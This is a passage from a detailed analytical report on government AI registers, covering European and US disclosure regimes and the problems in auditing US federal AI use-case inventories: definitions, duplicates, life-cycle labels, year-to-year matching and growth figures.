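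Some omissions are legitimate. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the Dutch government explains that organisations may withhold all or part of an entry about an algorithm that selects people for checks, because would-be fraudsters could study the risk factors and change their behaviour. Organisations must be able to justify this. Still, fraud detection can affect people seriously, so the exception may hide some of the systems the public would most want to know about. California published an entry for its unemployment fraud detector without listing the exact factors behind a score, which suggests that governments can often disclose that a system exists while withholding sensitive details.

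### The Dutch debate over compulsory registration

Members of the Dutch parliament have pressed for a fuller register for several years. In September 2025 the responsible junior minister, Eddie van Marum, rejected a legal duty to register for the time being. He argued in his letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), that the register was already growing, from 675 entries at the start of the year to about 1,000, and that ministries had promised to add their high-risk AI by the end of the year. He preferred to turn the government's guidance on algorithms into standards that an independent auditor could check. He also asked the government's internal auditors to test the register's quality and completeness.

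The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, coordinates oversight of algorithms. In its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), published in February, it rated progress on registration and transparency as insufficient, the same rating as six months earlier. The authority said the public can see only a selection of the algorithms in use because registration is hardly compulsory. It called for a registration duty for public organisations to be introduced soon.

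A duty would probably bring in many of the organisations that have not joined or have published nothing. It would do less about AI that an organisation doesn't recognise as AI. The authority also found that organisations often label AI systems as ordinary algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). A mislabelled system might be in the register but missing from any count of AI. California's first inventory was wrong even though the law required agencies to answer and nearly all of them did.

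### The British standard and the EU database

The United Kingdom made its register compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments publish records of what each tool does and how it influences decisions. The requirement covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Purely internal tools can therefore be left out, and departments may withhold information for reasons such as national security.

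Departments were slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the government had published only 33 records by that January, almost a year after the standard became compulsory. The number of tools the standard covered was unknown, so the share with published records can't be calculated. But it seems unlikely that all of central government had so few tools that affected or interacted with the public.

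The EU's planned database would cover companies as well as government. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to register most kinds of high-risk AI systems before selling them, and public authorities to register their use of such systems. Entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see, and AI for critical infrastructure goes into national registers. The public entries would therefore leave out some of the most sensitive uses, even if every organisation complied.

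EU lawmakers have also postponed part of the regime for high-risk AI. The duty to test such systems before using them now applies from December 2027, according to Monterie (2026), in *AP waarschuwt*. An organisation that rates its system as low-risk avoids this duty, which is the incentive that the Dutch auditors identified. But under the 2024 Act, a company that supplies AI for one of the listed high-risk areas must register the system even if the company concludes that it is not high-risk.

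### Can disclosure laws work?

Copeland and Glaberson think laws like AB 302 will keep failing because agencies report on themselves, nobody verifies the answers, and an agency that gets them wrong faces no penalty. Each agency also interprets the definition for itself, so it can decide that its own tools aren't covered. Copeland and Glaberson see the same pattern in New York, where a 2020 law requires the police to disclose their surveillance technology. The police department's inspector general and outside groups found that the department used loopholes and described its tools too vaguely for real oversight.

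Siegel Singh blames the way California carried out its law. The state polled officials by email, while the federal government gave agencies guidance and published most of their inventories. She argues that an inventory can work if a government hires technical experts, gives clear instructions and makes a sustained effort to collect answers. She acknowledges that many federal agencies at first failed to disclose all their uses.

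Siegel Singh published her argument in February 2026, four months before California's second inventory, so the results are a partial test of it. The number of reported systems rose from zero to eight even though the text of the law had not changed. That is good evidence that how a state carries out such a law matters, and it counts against the claim that AB 302 was bound to produce nothing. It is weaker evidence for her particular remedies. The department followed up, but its meetings could only confirm or remove systems, and it left agencies to decide whether to report more after the deadline. Its account gives no indication of newly hired experts. Clear instructions also have limits, since the IRS still left contractors' tools out of its inventory after years of increasingly detailed federal rules.

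The evidence from California supports Copeland and Glaberson's point about who decides what counts. The technology department says each agency decides for itself. It also notes that the six areas listed in the law omit others that a system might affect, such as tax. Yet the employment department reported a system that affects unemployment benefits, and the cannabis department reported one that affects business licensees, although neither area is among the six. Those agencies took the word "including" to mean that the six areas were only examples. A tax agency that read them as a complete list could leave out a comparable system and believe it had complied.

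The department questioned agencies that reported a system but had no similar process for those that reported none, so the claim that nobody verifies the answers is only partly right. It could fix much of this without a new law by interviewing a random sample of the agencies that answered "no". If 16 of the 165 "no" answers were wrong, a sample of 20 agencies would include at least one of the 16 almost nine times in ten. Staff could also search contracts and regulations before each interview, which would have turned up COMPAS.

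Better checks would not answer Copeland and Glaberson's broader objection that disclosure laws take the use of these systems for granted. They argue that governments build a bureaucracy around reporting such tools and make them seem normal, when legislators should be deciding whether to allow them. Even a complete inventory could have that effect, but legislators who want to restrict a system first need to know it exists. In May 2026, a California bill that would have barred state employees from relying solely on automated systems for decisions died in the legislature's appropriations process. The only inventory the state had published by then listed no high-risk systems, though the record doesn't show whether it influenced the outcome.

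## Checking that an entry is AI, is one use, and is in use

An entry that doesn't belong in a registry is easier to catch than a missing one, because an auditor can read it and question the people who wrote it. California agencies withdrew seven of about 15 reported systems after the state's technology department asked about them. For each entry, an auditor needs to check whether the tool meets the registry's definition of AI, whether the entry describes one use or several, and whether anyone is using the tool yet.

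### Is it AI?

US agencies take their definition of AI from a 2019 defence law. It has five overlapping parts, and a system has to fit only one of them:

- It works in varied and unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or it improves by learning from data.
- It solves tasks that call for humanlike abilities such as perception, planning or communication.
- Its designers meant it to think or act like a human.
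- It uses techniques, such as machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task.
- Its designers meant it to act rationally, by perceiving, planning and acting towards goals.

Under a broad reading, this definition covers a lot of ordinary software. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) made it easier to apply by excluding any system that follows only rules written by people. It also told agencies not to leave out a system just because it is simple, such as a model with few parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Under this guidance, software that routes help-desk calls using a thousand handwritten rules isn't AI, but a tiny model that learned to route them from past calls could well be.

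GAO's 2023 report on federal AI describes tax preparation software as part of a "first wave" of AI because programmers build experts' rules into it. OMB's 2024 guidance, however, would exclude from the inventory any software that only follows such rules.

Staff within a single agency can disagree about whether a tool is AI. The Department of Homeland Security's 2022 inventory listed a tool called Automated Scoring and Feedback as AI. The tool is part of a service that the department's cybersecurity agency runs to share information about cyber threats with companies and other governments. It checks whether other sources support a report and attaches a confidence score. In July 2023, after GAO had held interviews and requested documents, staff at the cybersecurity agency said the tool was never developed or implemented as AI. The department's central technology office, which compiled the inventory,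 said it included the tool because it met the law's broad definition of AI. GAO accepted the staff's account and concluded that the inventory was inaccurate.

The two offices may have been answering different questions, since the staff were describing how they had built the tool and the technology office was applying a legal definition. Software can meet that definition even if its developers never thought of it as AI. The most useful evidence would be how the tool produces its scores. OMB's 2024 guidance would exclude the tool if staff wrote the scoring rules by hand, but it would probably belong in the inventory if a model learned them from past reports.

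The technology office had reviewed 79 submissions that year and published 21. It compared the descriptions with the legal definition and removed sensitive uses and pure research, but it relied on the submitting offices to judge correctly whether a use was AI. The tool's staff told GAO they didn't understand how to remove an entry, and this one was still listed in November 2023. GAO recommended that the department start verifying its entries. The department agreed, but GAO's web page for the report lists the recommendation as open.

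GAO examined only two cybersecurity entries, too few to estimate what share of the department's inventory was not AI. The State Department provides a larger sample. It submitted 71 uses for fiscal 2022, and its officials told GAO that they had removed 15 uses from the inventory because they were not AI. By the department's own account, about a fifth of its list should not have been included.

An entry can also be correct one year and doubtful the next. Agencies had to list every regression model in 2023 but not in 2024. A simple regression that forecasts how many calls an agency's help line will get, for example, clearly belonged in the 2023 inventory. In 2024 the agency had to decide whether the model met the legal definition of AI, and couldn't exclude it merely for being simple. One official might argue that it qualifies because it learns from data, and another that it doesn't because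 it approximates no cognitive task. IRS officials told GAO that the definition of AI was a moving target, although the latest government-wide guidance still uses the 2019 text. An auditor should judge each entry by the guidance for its own year.

The best evidence that an entry is AI is usually a technical document that gives the type of model and the data behind it. The IRS requires staff to submit one before putting a use into operation. Readers with only the public file can check the fields that list the kind of AI and its training data. A blank field is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove much, because agencies leave many fields blank and don't have to complete every field for every use.

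### Is it one use?

OMB defines a use case as a "specific scenario" in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI for its work. Under this definition, people can easily disagree about where one scenario ends and another begins. GAO and the IRS disagreed about two entries in the IRS's June 2025 inventory.

One entry covers a tool that the IRS built to help choose tax returns to audit for research. Two other business units now use it to choose audits of taxpayers who seem likely to have broken the rules. The IRS lists all three uses in one row and argues they share a similar goal. GAO thinks they need separate rows because the programmes affect different groups of taxpayers, and a tool that works well in its original setting may bring new risks in another. Separate rows would let the IRS record when each use began and decide whether each one is high-impact.

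The other entry combines a code translator with a chatbot that answers questions about code. IRS officials argued that both tools serve one scenario and that the agency's definition lets one use case contain several models. GAO replied that the definition also refers to a specific business use, and that translating code and explaining it are different purposes. It wants the IRS to weigh the benefits and risks of each tool separately.

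GAO has the better argument about the audit tool. Each row holds only one start date, one life-cycle stage and one high-impact label, so if the three settings differ on any of these, a single row will be wrong for at least one setting. Choosing returns for a research sample and choosing taxpayers for enforcement may well differ in how much they affect people. The case for separating the coding tools is weaker, because the same staff use both in the same work and the risks may be similar. Many products also contain several models, and giving each model its own row would split single products across many rows. Still, if the IRS retired the chatbot and kept the translator, no single stage would be correct for a joint row.

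Splitting both entries would barely change the IRS's count of active uses, raising it from 126 to 129. Inconsistent splitting has a larger effect on the count for taxpayer services, where 13 of the 24 entries are bots (11 voice bots and two chatbots) that answer taxpayers' questions on different topics. If the IRS had treated answering taxpayers' questions as one scenario, as it did with choosing audits, those 13 entries could have been one. That would have left taxpayer services with 12 entries, with no change in the software or in the nearly 25 million sessions that the bots handled in the 2025 filing season.

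The IRS's guide for staff didn't explain when to fill in more than one entry, and its checklist for reviewers had no step for confirming that an entry described a single use. An auditor can check this by asking the owners whether the tools run independently, which units use them and whose cases they affect. In the public file, a row that names several offices or describes two unrelated outputs deserves a closer look, though it may still be correct, since several offices can share one use.

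### The separate file for common commercial products

In 2024, agencies had to say whether each use in the main inventory relied solely on off-the-shelf or free products. For 2025, OMB considered it impractical to list every such use individually, so an agency can report each of twenty common ones once, however many offices use it. These include office writing tasks, booking travel, unlocking phones by facial recognition, searching for agency information and managing cybersecurity controls.

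Moving rows to the separate file can shrink the main inventory even if the agency keeps all its AI. Suppose an agency had 100 rows in 2024, and 15 of them were writing assistants and similar office tools. If it moves those 15 to the separate file, the main inventory falls to 85 rows, and a reader who looks only at the main inventory will see a 15% drop.

Adding the two files together doesn't solve the problem, because they count different things. A row in the main file might be one laboratory's pilot, while a row in the commercial file might be a chatbot that 50,000 employees can open. The rules also allow agencies to report common uses collectively but don't require it, so one agency could keep its chatbot in the main file while another moves the same product to the commercial file. The categories leave room for judgement too. One is generating code, so an agency could plausibly put an off-the-shelf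 tool for translating old code there, and it would no longer have to decide how many rows the tool needs in the main file.

FedScoop reports that 2025 was the first year in which some agencies published a separate inventory of commercial products. Many of the entries were chatbots or AI features built into programs and phones. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* page offers a consolidated file with estimated numbers of licences for each category of use. These estimates indicate scale much better than a checkbox does, although an employee with a licence may not use the product.

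### Is it in use?

The field for the life-cycle stage should show whether a tool is in use, but its labels have changed several times. For fiscal 2022, agencies chose between "planned" and three lengths of time in production. By June 2025, the IRS was using five stages that followed OMB's guidance at the time. OMB's guidance for the 2025 inventory has four. The labels match only roughly:

| Fiscal 2022 | Five-stage version | 2025 inventory |
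|---|---|---|
| Planned | Initiation, or acquisition and/or development | Pre-deployment |
| No separate label | Implementation and assessment | Pre-deployment or pilot, depending on the use |
| In production: less than 6 months, less than 1 year or more than 1 year | Operation and maintenance | Deployed |
| No separate label | Retirement | Retired |

Even a tool labelled "deployed" may have no users. OMB applies the label to a use that an agency is "actively" authorising or using, so a tool could qualify once staff have permission to use it. None of the four labels fits a paused use well. In June 2025 the IRS had 14 uses on pause that it might restart.

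Under the 2024 guidance, a use counted as planned once an agency had set aside money or other resources for it, or had approved a formal plan to develop or buy it. Many such projects never reach the public. To find out whether a tool is in use, an auditor should look for recent activity logs or ask the staff who are supposed to use it. A contract, a budget line or an announcement is much weaker evidence, because each can exist before the tool works or after people stop using it.

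For fiscal 2022, agencies could confirm that only a small minority of their listed AI was running. GAO sorted the 1,241 entries by stage:

| Reported stage | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 516 | 42% |
| In production | 228 | 18% |
| Unknown | 346 | 28% |
| Other | 151 | 12% |

The 18% is a minimum. If every entry in the last two rows had been in production, the share would have been 58%. The true figure was probably well below that, because "other" included labels such as "exploratory". But it also included uses that the Department of Veterans Affairs had marked "FDA approved", meaning cleared by the US medical regulator, and some of those may have been in daily use. Officials at the department told GAO that the permitted labels didn't fit their projects and didn't include "other".

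In the 2025 inventory, Brookings found that nearly 60% of the entries with deployment information were pilots or still in pre-deployment. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside site that rebuilds its figures from OMB's file, counts 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed uses and 314 retired ones. That leaves 338 of the 3,611 entries without any of the four labels, so between 29% and 38% of all entries were deployed, depending on how many of the 338 were. At least 314 entries, about 9%, described AI that agencies had already stopped using.

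The Dutch audit of 70 government organisations gave a similar result. Of the 433 AI systems the organisations named, 167 were experiments and 120 (28%) were in regular use. The auditors asked about the previous five years and used their own categories, so the similarity to the US figure may be a coincidence. But in both countries, the headline total was about three times the number of systems in operation.

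### The Department of Veterans Affairs

Changes in an inventory's total can be even more misleading. Nextgov's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs listed 227 uses in 2024 and 367 in 2025, a 62% increase. Active uses rose only 6%, from 130 to 138.

| Veterans Affairs | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
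| All entries | 227 | 367 | +62% |
| Active uses | 130 | 138 | +6% |
| Active share of entries | 57% | 38% | |

The 2024 total is slightly uncertain. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, and OMB's summary of the combined 2024 file both give 229. The list grew by 60% from that total, so the difference hardly matters here.

MeriTalk also breaks down the 2025 list into 138 deployed uses, 21 pilots, 136 uses in pre-deployment and 72 retired uses left over from the 2024 list. Without the retired uses, the department had 295 current or planned uses, 30% more than the whole 2024 list. Most of the growth therefore came from projects that were not yet in full use and from old ones that the department had just stopped.

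The 6% figure is also uncertain because the department labelled its active uses "operation and maintenance" in 2024 and "deployed" in 2025, and the two labels may not cover exactly the same tools. Nor does the net change of eight show how many of the 138 active uses in 2025 were newly deployed. If all 72 retired uses had been active in 2024, only 58 of the original 130 would have remained, and 80 uses would have been newly deployed. If none of the 72 had been active, as few as eight could have been newly deployed.

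These distinctions easily disappear when a total is quoted outside the inventory. GovCIO Media's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise* described all 367 entries as active use cases. That total is more than two and a half times the number the department had deployed, and it includes 72 uses that no longer existed.

### Research at NASA and the Department of Energy

Research projects are usually furthest from everyday use, and many don't have to be in the inventory at all. The exemption for them changed between 2024 and 2025:

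| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Research and development, including work to devise new applications | Basic research and applied research |
| Agencies must list it anyway if | it controls or significantly influences decisions or outcomes about individuals, or it has an approved agreement to move into agency operations | either of the 2024 conditions applies, or the purpose is to develop particular AI applications for the agency's own use |

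The last condition for 2025 brings in a lot of work that agencies could previously leave out. For example, NASA might be developing a tool that helps a planetary rover pick out rocks that scientists want to study, similar to one it reported for fiscal 2022. Under the 2024 rules, NASA could omit the tool during development if nobody had approved its move into operations. The 2025 rules would require NASA to list it, because engineers are building it for NASA to use. A study of how neural networks learn, with no particular application in mind, would still be exempt.

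NASA's inventory grew from 18 entries to 425, which the agency attributed to newly reported research. Jennifer Dooren, a NASA spokeswoman, told FedScoop that the agency was responding to changed requirements and to feedback on its 2024 submissions. She also said that most of NASA's AI systems were still in research or discovery, partly because the safety standards for human spaceflight are so strict. The count of 425 therefore greatly overstates the number of AI systems running at NASA, and the increase does not mean that the agency adopted 407 new ones in a year.

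Earlier figures support her explanation. NASA reported 390 uses for fiscal 2022, the most of any agency in GAO's 2023 report, and was one of the nine agencies that GAO found had wrongly included research. Totals of 390, 18 and 425 would be very strange as a measure of how much AI NASA was using. They make more sense if NASA had a large number of research projects throughout, listed many in 2022, left most out in 2024 and included them again in 2025. The totals don't show whether these were largely the same projects, and some of the 425 are probably new.

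The Department of Energy's count has also gone up and down. The department reported 117 uses for fiscal 2022. FedScoop writes that the inventory grew in 2023, which the department attributed to clearer guidance on what counted as research and development, and shrank in 2024. It had 79 entries that year and 340 in 2025. The narrower exemption probably explains part of the latest increase, since much of the department's work takes place in research laboratories. But the department is also developing AI models for science, energy and security, so part of the growth may be real.

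A reader can't easily remove research projects to get a fairer comparison, because the 2025 file has no field that marks an entry as research. The topic "science" can include a tool that has been running for years. "Pre-deployment" covers both research intended for the agency's use and ordinary products that the agency is about to buy. To tell these apart, an auditor would need the project plan, which should name the intended users, and any agreement to move the work into operations.

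## Duplicates, outdated entries and comparisons between years

The Department of Justice has two entries in the federal inventory titled "Thomson Reuters CLEAR", the name of a commercial service for searching records about people and businesses. Das and colleagues point out that the entries come from different offices, although they look like duplicates. One belongs to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, and the other to the US National Central Bureau, which links American police to Interpol.

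### One product, several uses

OMB counts the scenarios in which an agency uses AI, so two offices that search the same service for different purposes have two use cases. Two entries are duplicates if they describe the same use. One way to check is to ask whether both entries would become wrong if one office stopped using the tool. If so, one of them is probably a duplicate. If the firearms bureau cancelled CLEAR, the other office's entry would still be correct, so both entries belong in the inventory.

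Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counts 102 entries that run on some version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Most of these are probably separate uses, so removing 101 of them as duplicates would be a mistake. However, a count of the different products the government depends on should include Copilot only once. Copilot also appears in the separate file for common commercial products, where 37 of 45 agencies named it. If an agency reported the same use of Copilot in both files, searching either file alone would not reveal the duplicate.

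Two Justice Department offices, the Bureau of Prisons and the Office of Justice Programs, each list PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Brookings says these appear to be the same use, although the offices gave them different risk labels. Both entries describe a tool that produces risk scores, but they don't show whether both offices use the scores or one only has some responsibility for the tool. Federal employees also told Brookings that some agencies had listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata as AI uses, occasionally more than once. Those rows may be both duplicates and false inclusions.

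GAO looked for duplicates when it tested the IRS's inventories from 2022 to 2025. Its report doesn't list duplicate rows among the quality problems it describes. What GAO did find was overlap between projects:

- At least six uses extracted data from paper tax forms. They came from different vendors and were spread across five business units.
- Two uses from different vendors helped to modernise old computer code.
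- Two business units had each built a tool to find possible audit issues on the same tax form. Officials at one of them said they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other tool sooner.

Overlap of this kind may waste money, but each project exists and needs its own entry. Deleting the entries for five of the six form-reading tools would make the inventory less accurate. GAO's summary of its 2023 audit of 20 agencies mentions blank fields and entries that were not AI, but no duplicates. True duplicates therefore seem to be a smaller problem than omissions, though neither source gives a government-wide rate.

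### How entries go out of date

OMB encourages agencies to update their public lists between the yearly reports but requires this only in a few cases involving high-impact uses, so a correct entry can become outdated within months.

The study by Das and colleagues indicates how quickly entries become outdated. It matched 1,332 uses between the 2024 and 2025 files, of which 1,261 had a recognisable life-cycle stage in both years. By 2025, 459 of these (36%) had moved to a different stage. Some of this is relabelling, because OMB changed the list of stages, and 45 uses went backwards, for example from deployed to pre-deployment. But many plans really did end. Of the 543 matched uses in pre-deployment in 2024, agencies had deployed 75 a year later and retired 128.

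Staff losses at the IRS show how an inventory can become outdated. Many of the people who worked on AI left between January and May 2025, often at short notice. Officials told GAO that the remaining staff could have trouble working out which uses were active, paused or cancelled. One technology team that supported 11 uses lost half its staff and two staffing contracts, and the IRS paused or suspended support for 10 of those uses. The agency also cancelled the contract for a translation tool without consulting the officials responsible for it. If an inventory depends on those officials for updates, its entries will be outdated whenever they don't know about such changes.

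In June 2025 the IRS inventory labelled nine uses as permanently retired and 14 as paused, and GAO warned that both figures might be too low. By September the IRS had retired both code tools and two of the six form-reading tools. Its AI governance team had asked for a full update in August, so the list the Treasury published in January 2026 should include many of these changes. But anyone using the June inventory over the summer would have counted several projects that were about to end.

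Agencies also change their own lists after OMB has copied them. According to Government Executive, OMB last updated its combined 2025 file on 14 April 2026. In July the Department of Homeland Security retired four uses, including Hurricane Score, which scores individuals and can influence how strict their requirements are. An analyst could not tell from the April file that the department had retired these uses.

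Agencies can drop retired uses from their next inventory. FedScoop reported that about 9% of the 2025 entries were retired, so the next total could fall by roughly 300 even if agencies kept all their working AI. Some agencies keep retired entries for longer than they need to. Das and colleagues found 21 uses that were retired in 2024 and still listed as retired in 2025.

Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in a study that Das and colleagues cite, found two German register platforms that published no requirement to update entries and kept no earlier versions. Readers of such a register can't tell whether an entry is current or years out of date.

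### Matching entries without identifiers

Comparing two years properly means finding the same use in both files. A persistent identifier would make this easy because it stays the same when the name or description changes. The federal files don't have one. The 2024 file has no identifier column, and the 2023 and 2025 files use different identifier formats. In the 2025 file, 704 of the 3,611 entries (19%) have no identifier.

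Agencies can delete the code column before publishing their inventories, and FedScoop reported that OMB works from the published lists. Some of the missing codes may therefore exist inside government. Other agencies may never have assigned codes. Brookings names the Departments of Education, State, and Health and Human Services among those whose 2025 inventories had no unique identifiers.

Das and colleagues therefore had to match entries by their text. They compared entries only within the same agency, after removing differences in capital letters and punctuation and standalone words such as "AI". They then applied four exact-match rules in order, each to the entries that the previous rules had left over:

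1. The identifiers are the same. This rule found no matches.
2. The titles are the same. This found 1,126 matches between 2024 and 2025.
3. Several entries share a title, but the name of the bureau shows which belongs with which, as with the two CLEAR entries. This added 18.
4. One title begins with the other, and the shorter has at least 40 characters. This added another 18. One was a search tool at the National Archives whose 2025 title was the old one with "(aka ArchiAI)" on the end.

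For the remaining entries, they gave every possible pair a similarity score between 0 and 1:

**score = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau**

Each part is a score between 0 and 1. The title score combines how closely the titles' letters match with how many words they share. "Climate Change Assessment Tool" in 2024 and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" in 2025 scored 0.51 for their titles, 0.18 for their descriptions and 1 for the bureau. The total is 0.72 × 0.51 + 0.20 × 0.18 + 0.08 × 1, or about 0.48.

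The next step was to pair the entries with the Hungarian algorithm, which uses the scores of all possible pairs to find the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest combined score. An entry may not get its highest-scoring partner if pairing that partner with another entry makes the combined score higher.

Finally, the first author read the pairs that scored at least 0.48 and also passed a minimum for title, or for title and description together. The two assessment tools only just qualified, and the author rejected the pair. The author accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", although they scored only slightly higher, at 0.51, and their descriptions had no similarity. The "NIH Grants Virtual Assistant" and the "NBS Virtual Assistant" scored 0.56, but the author remained uncertain about them. The score helps find candidate pairs, but someone still has to read them to decide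 whether they match.

| Years compared | Exact-match rules | Accepted after review | Total matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 212 | 42 | 254 |
| 2024 and 2025 | 1,162 | 170 | 1,332 |
| 2023 and 2025 | 189 | 38 | 227 |

Das and colleagues could follow only 150 uses through all three years. They linked the 2023–2024 matches to the 2024–2025 ones, then checked the results against the direct matches between 2023 and 2025. The two agreed in 143 of the 144 cases where a direct match existed. This agreement is reassuring, but all three comparisons used the same method and would tend to share the same errors. Only one person reviewed the uncertain pairs, and there is no list of correct matches to test the method against. An agency that gave an old title to a new tool would also produce a false match.

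### What an unmatched entry means

The matching leaves 801 of the 2,133 entries in 2024 without a successor, and 2,279 of the 3,611 in 2025 without a predecessor. It is tempting to read these as 801 uses that ended and 2,279 that began, but there are many other ways to lose a match:

- The agency may have renamed the use and rewritten its description.
- It may have merged two entries or split one.
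- It may have moved the use to another bureau or to the separate commercial file.
- A change in the rules may have brought in an old research project or let the agency drop one.
- The agency may have withheld the use from the public list.

The rule on retired uses also raises doubts about the 801. If an agency listed a use in 2024 and then stopped it, the 2025 file should still include it, marked as retired. If every agency followed this rule, a missing entry usually wouldn't mean that the use had ended. Some entries may be missing because an agency had nobody left to report them. The US Agency for International Development, for example, had 137 entries in 2024, and the government dismantled the agency in 2025.

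Matching entries by identical titles alone would have missed 206 of the 1,332 pairs, and each missed pair would have looked like one use ending and another starting. Brookings matched entries by agency and name, and warns that its analysis leaves out uses that agencies renamed.

### Answers that appeared and vanished

Even when both files include the same use, the answers about it may not be comparable. Agencies had to answer some questions in only one of the two years, and others only for certain stages or risk labels. Das and colleagues compared answers only where the rules required an answer in both years. They could therefore compare 548 of the 1,332 matched uses on how the agency had obtained the AI, and 26 on impact assessments.

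Most of the changes came from two departments. Across four questions, the Department of Justice supplied 89% of the answers that were blank in 2024 and filled in by 2025. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of those that went from filled in to blank. Three of the four show the pattern well:

| Question | Uses compared | Answers gained | Of which Justice | Answers lost | Of which Veterans Affairs |
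|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data did the agency use to build or test the AI? | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
| Does it involve personally identifiable information? | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| Does it have a security authorisation? | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

One department had started filling in fields that it used to leave empty, while another had stopped. Someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that federal agencies in general had become more open about their data.

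Useful detail can disappear from one year to the next. In 2024 Veterans Affairs described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including medical conditions, laboratory results and social history. It listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as inputs, and stated that the system involved no personally identifiable information. In 2025 it left all three answers blank. Nothing in the record indicates that the system had changed. A careful reader would use the 2024 description as the latest available, and note its age, rather than take the blanks as evidence that the model no longer uses race.

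Answers to the same question can also reverse from one year to the next. The Interior Department answered "yes" to the question about security authorisation for about 75% of its matched uses in 2024, and "no" for about 88% in 2025. The department may have changed its security process or, just as plausibly, how it read the question. An authorisation can cover a larger system that includes the AI, so either answer could be defensible for the same tool.

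Changes in the form can produce an apparent trend. When common commercial uses moved to the separate file in 2025, the share of agencies reporting commercial AI for summarising long reports rose from 39% to 87%. Adoption surely grew, but giving one "yes" for a whole agency is also much easier than making a separate entry for each use. We therefore can't tell from the files how much of the increase is real.

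Das and colleagues recommend giving each use in the inventory a permanent public identifier and linking entries that agencies rename, merge, split or move. Old answers and retired entries would stay visible with their dates, and a log would record every change to the questions. They also want the public file to distinguish a blank from an answer that is pending, withheld or no longer required. Their other proposals include explaining any change of risk label and describing more fully how people oversee the AI.

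The identifier is probably the easiest of these to add. OMB already tells agencies not to reuse the code of a retired use, which implies that codes are meant to last. Requiring agencies to publish the identifier column would remove much of the guesswork for those that already have stable codes. Staff would still have to decide whether a rebuilt tool is the same use, and the IRS and GAO could disagree about whether to list one row or three under any numbering scheme. Canada will soon face the same choice, because its second federal AI register is due by the end of 2026 and will replace the first. Das and colleagues expect similar breaks in the record unless the new register has persistent identifiers and a log of changes.

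### How fast did the inventory grow?

Government Executive reported that the federal inventory grew by 105% in 2025, while Brookings put the increase at 69%. Both used 3,611 entries for 2025 but different totals for 2024.

The lower total, 1,757, comes from OMB's first summary, dated one day after agencies' submissions were due. By 23 January 2025, OMB had raised it to 2,133 by adding four agencies to the original 37. They were the Departments of Justice (240 uses), Transportation (66) and Education (54), and the National Credit Union Administration (16). Their 376 uses account for the entire difference between the two totals.

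The 105% figure therefore counts all 314 of the Justice Department's 2025 entries as growth, because the 2024 file used in the calculation omits the department. The revised total is the right one to use.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2024 total | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105.5% |
| Revised 2024 total | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69.3% |
| Revised total, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 50.6% |
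| Revised total, without NASA and the Department of Energy | 2,036 | 2,846 | 39.8% |

Leaving out NASA is reasonable because the agency attributed its jump from 18 to 425 to newly reported research. Removing the Energy Department is harder to justify because part of its increase may be real. Removing the fastest-growing agencies will always lower the rate, so an analyst needs a reason other than fast growth for each exclusion. The 51% is the better estimate of growth in the list, but it still includes retired uses, unfinished projects and existing AI that other agencies reported for the first time.

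The matched uses suggest that deployed AI grew more slowly. Agencies had deployed 584 of them in 2024 and 579 in 2025. But a matched group can't measure growth on its own, because older uses are more likely to have ended than to have multiplied. AI Analytics counted 1,040 deployed uses in the 2025 file, which leaves about 460 with no match in 2024. Any overall growth in deployed AI must come from those 460, and the files don't show how many of them are new.

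The comparison between 2023 and 2024 has a similar problem. The combined file tripled in size, but when GAO compared the same 11 agencies in both years, it found a 94% increase, from 571 uses to 1,110, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agency AI use doubled in 2024, GAO finds* (2025). Using the same agencies removes the effect of new ones joining but not the effect of the new reporting rules, so the 94% measures growth in documented uses, which isn't necessarily growth in actual use.

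Sources also differ on how many agencies reported in 2025. Brookings gives 41 and Government Executive gives 56, and neither explains the difference. They most likely counted different kinds of submission, but this is a guess without a list of the 56. An agency with no individual uses can still file the list of common commercial products, and 45 agencies appear in that file. An agency that uses no AI must notify OMB, and a count of submissions might include those notices.

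The apparent increase from 41 agencies in 2024 to 56 in 2025 is not a reliable measure of participation, because it may come entirely from how agencies were counted. Brookings also counted 41 agencies in 2025, but nine of them were reporting uses for the first time, so at least nine agencies in the 2024 file must be missing from its 2025 count.

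## Checking the risk labels

When an agency gives an AI use the wrong risk label, the inventory's total stays the same, but the inventory may lack the information that would reveal the mistake. Each federal agency rates the risk of its own AI, and the rating determines which questions the agency must answer. For 2025, OMB asked nine questions about safeguards, but only about uses that an agency had fully deployed and labelled high-impact. The questions covered testing, impact assessments, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, staff training, fail-safes, appeals and public feedback.

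An agency that labels the same tool "not high-impact" can skip all nine answers and doesn't have to explain its choice. An intermediate label, "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", is for tools in categories that OMB normally treats as high-impact. It requires a written justification but none of the nine answers.

Under OMB's memo M-25-21, US agencies must put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. This gives them an incentive to rate systems low, much like the one Dutch auditors described.

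### What the labels mean

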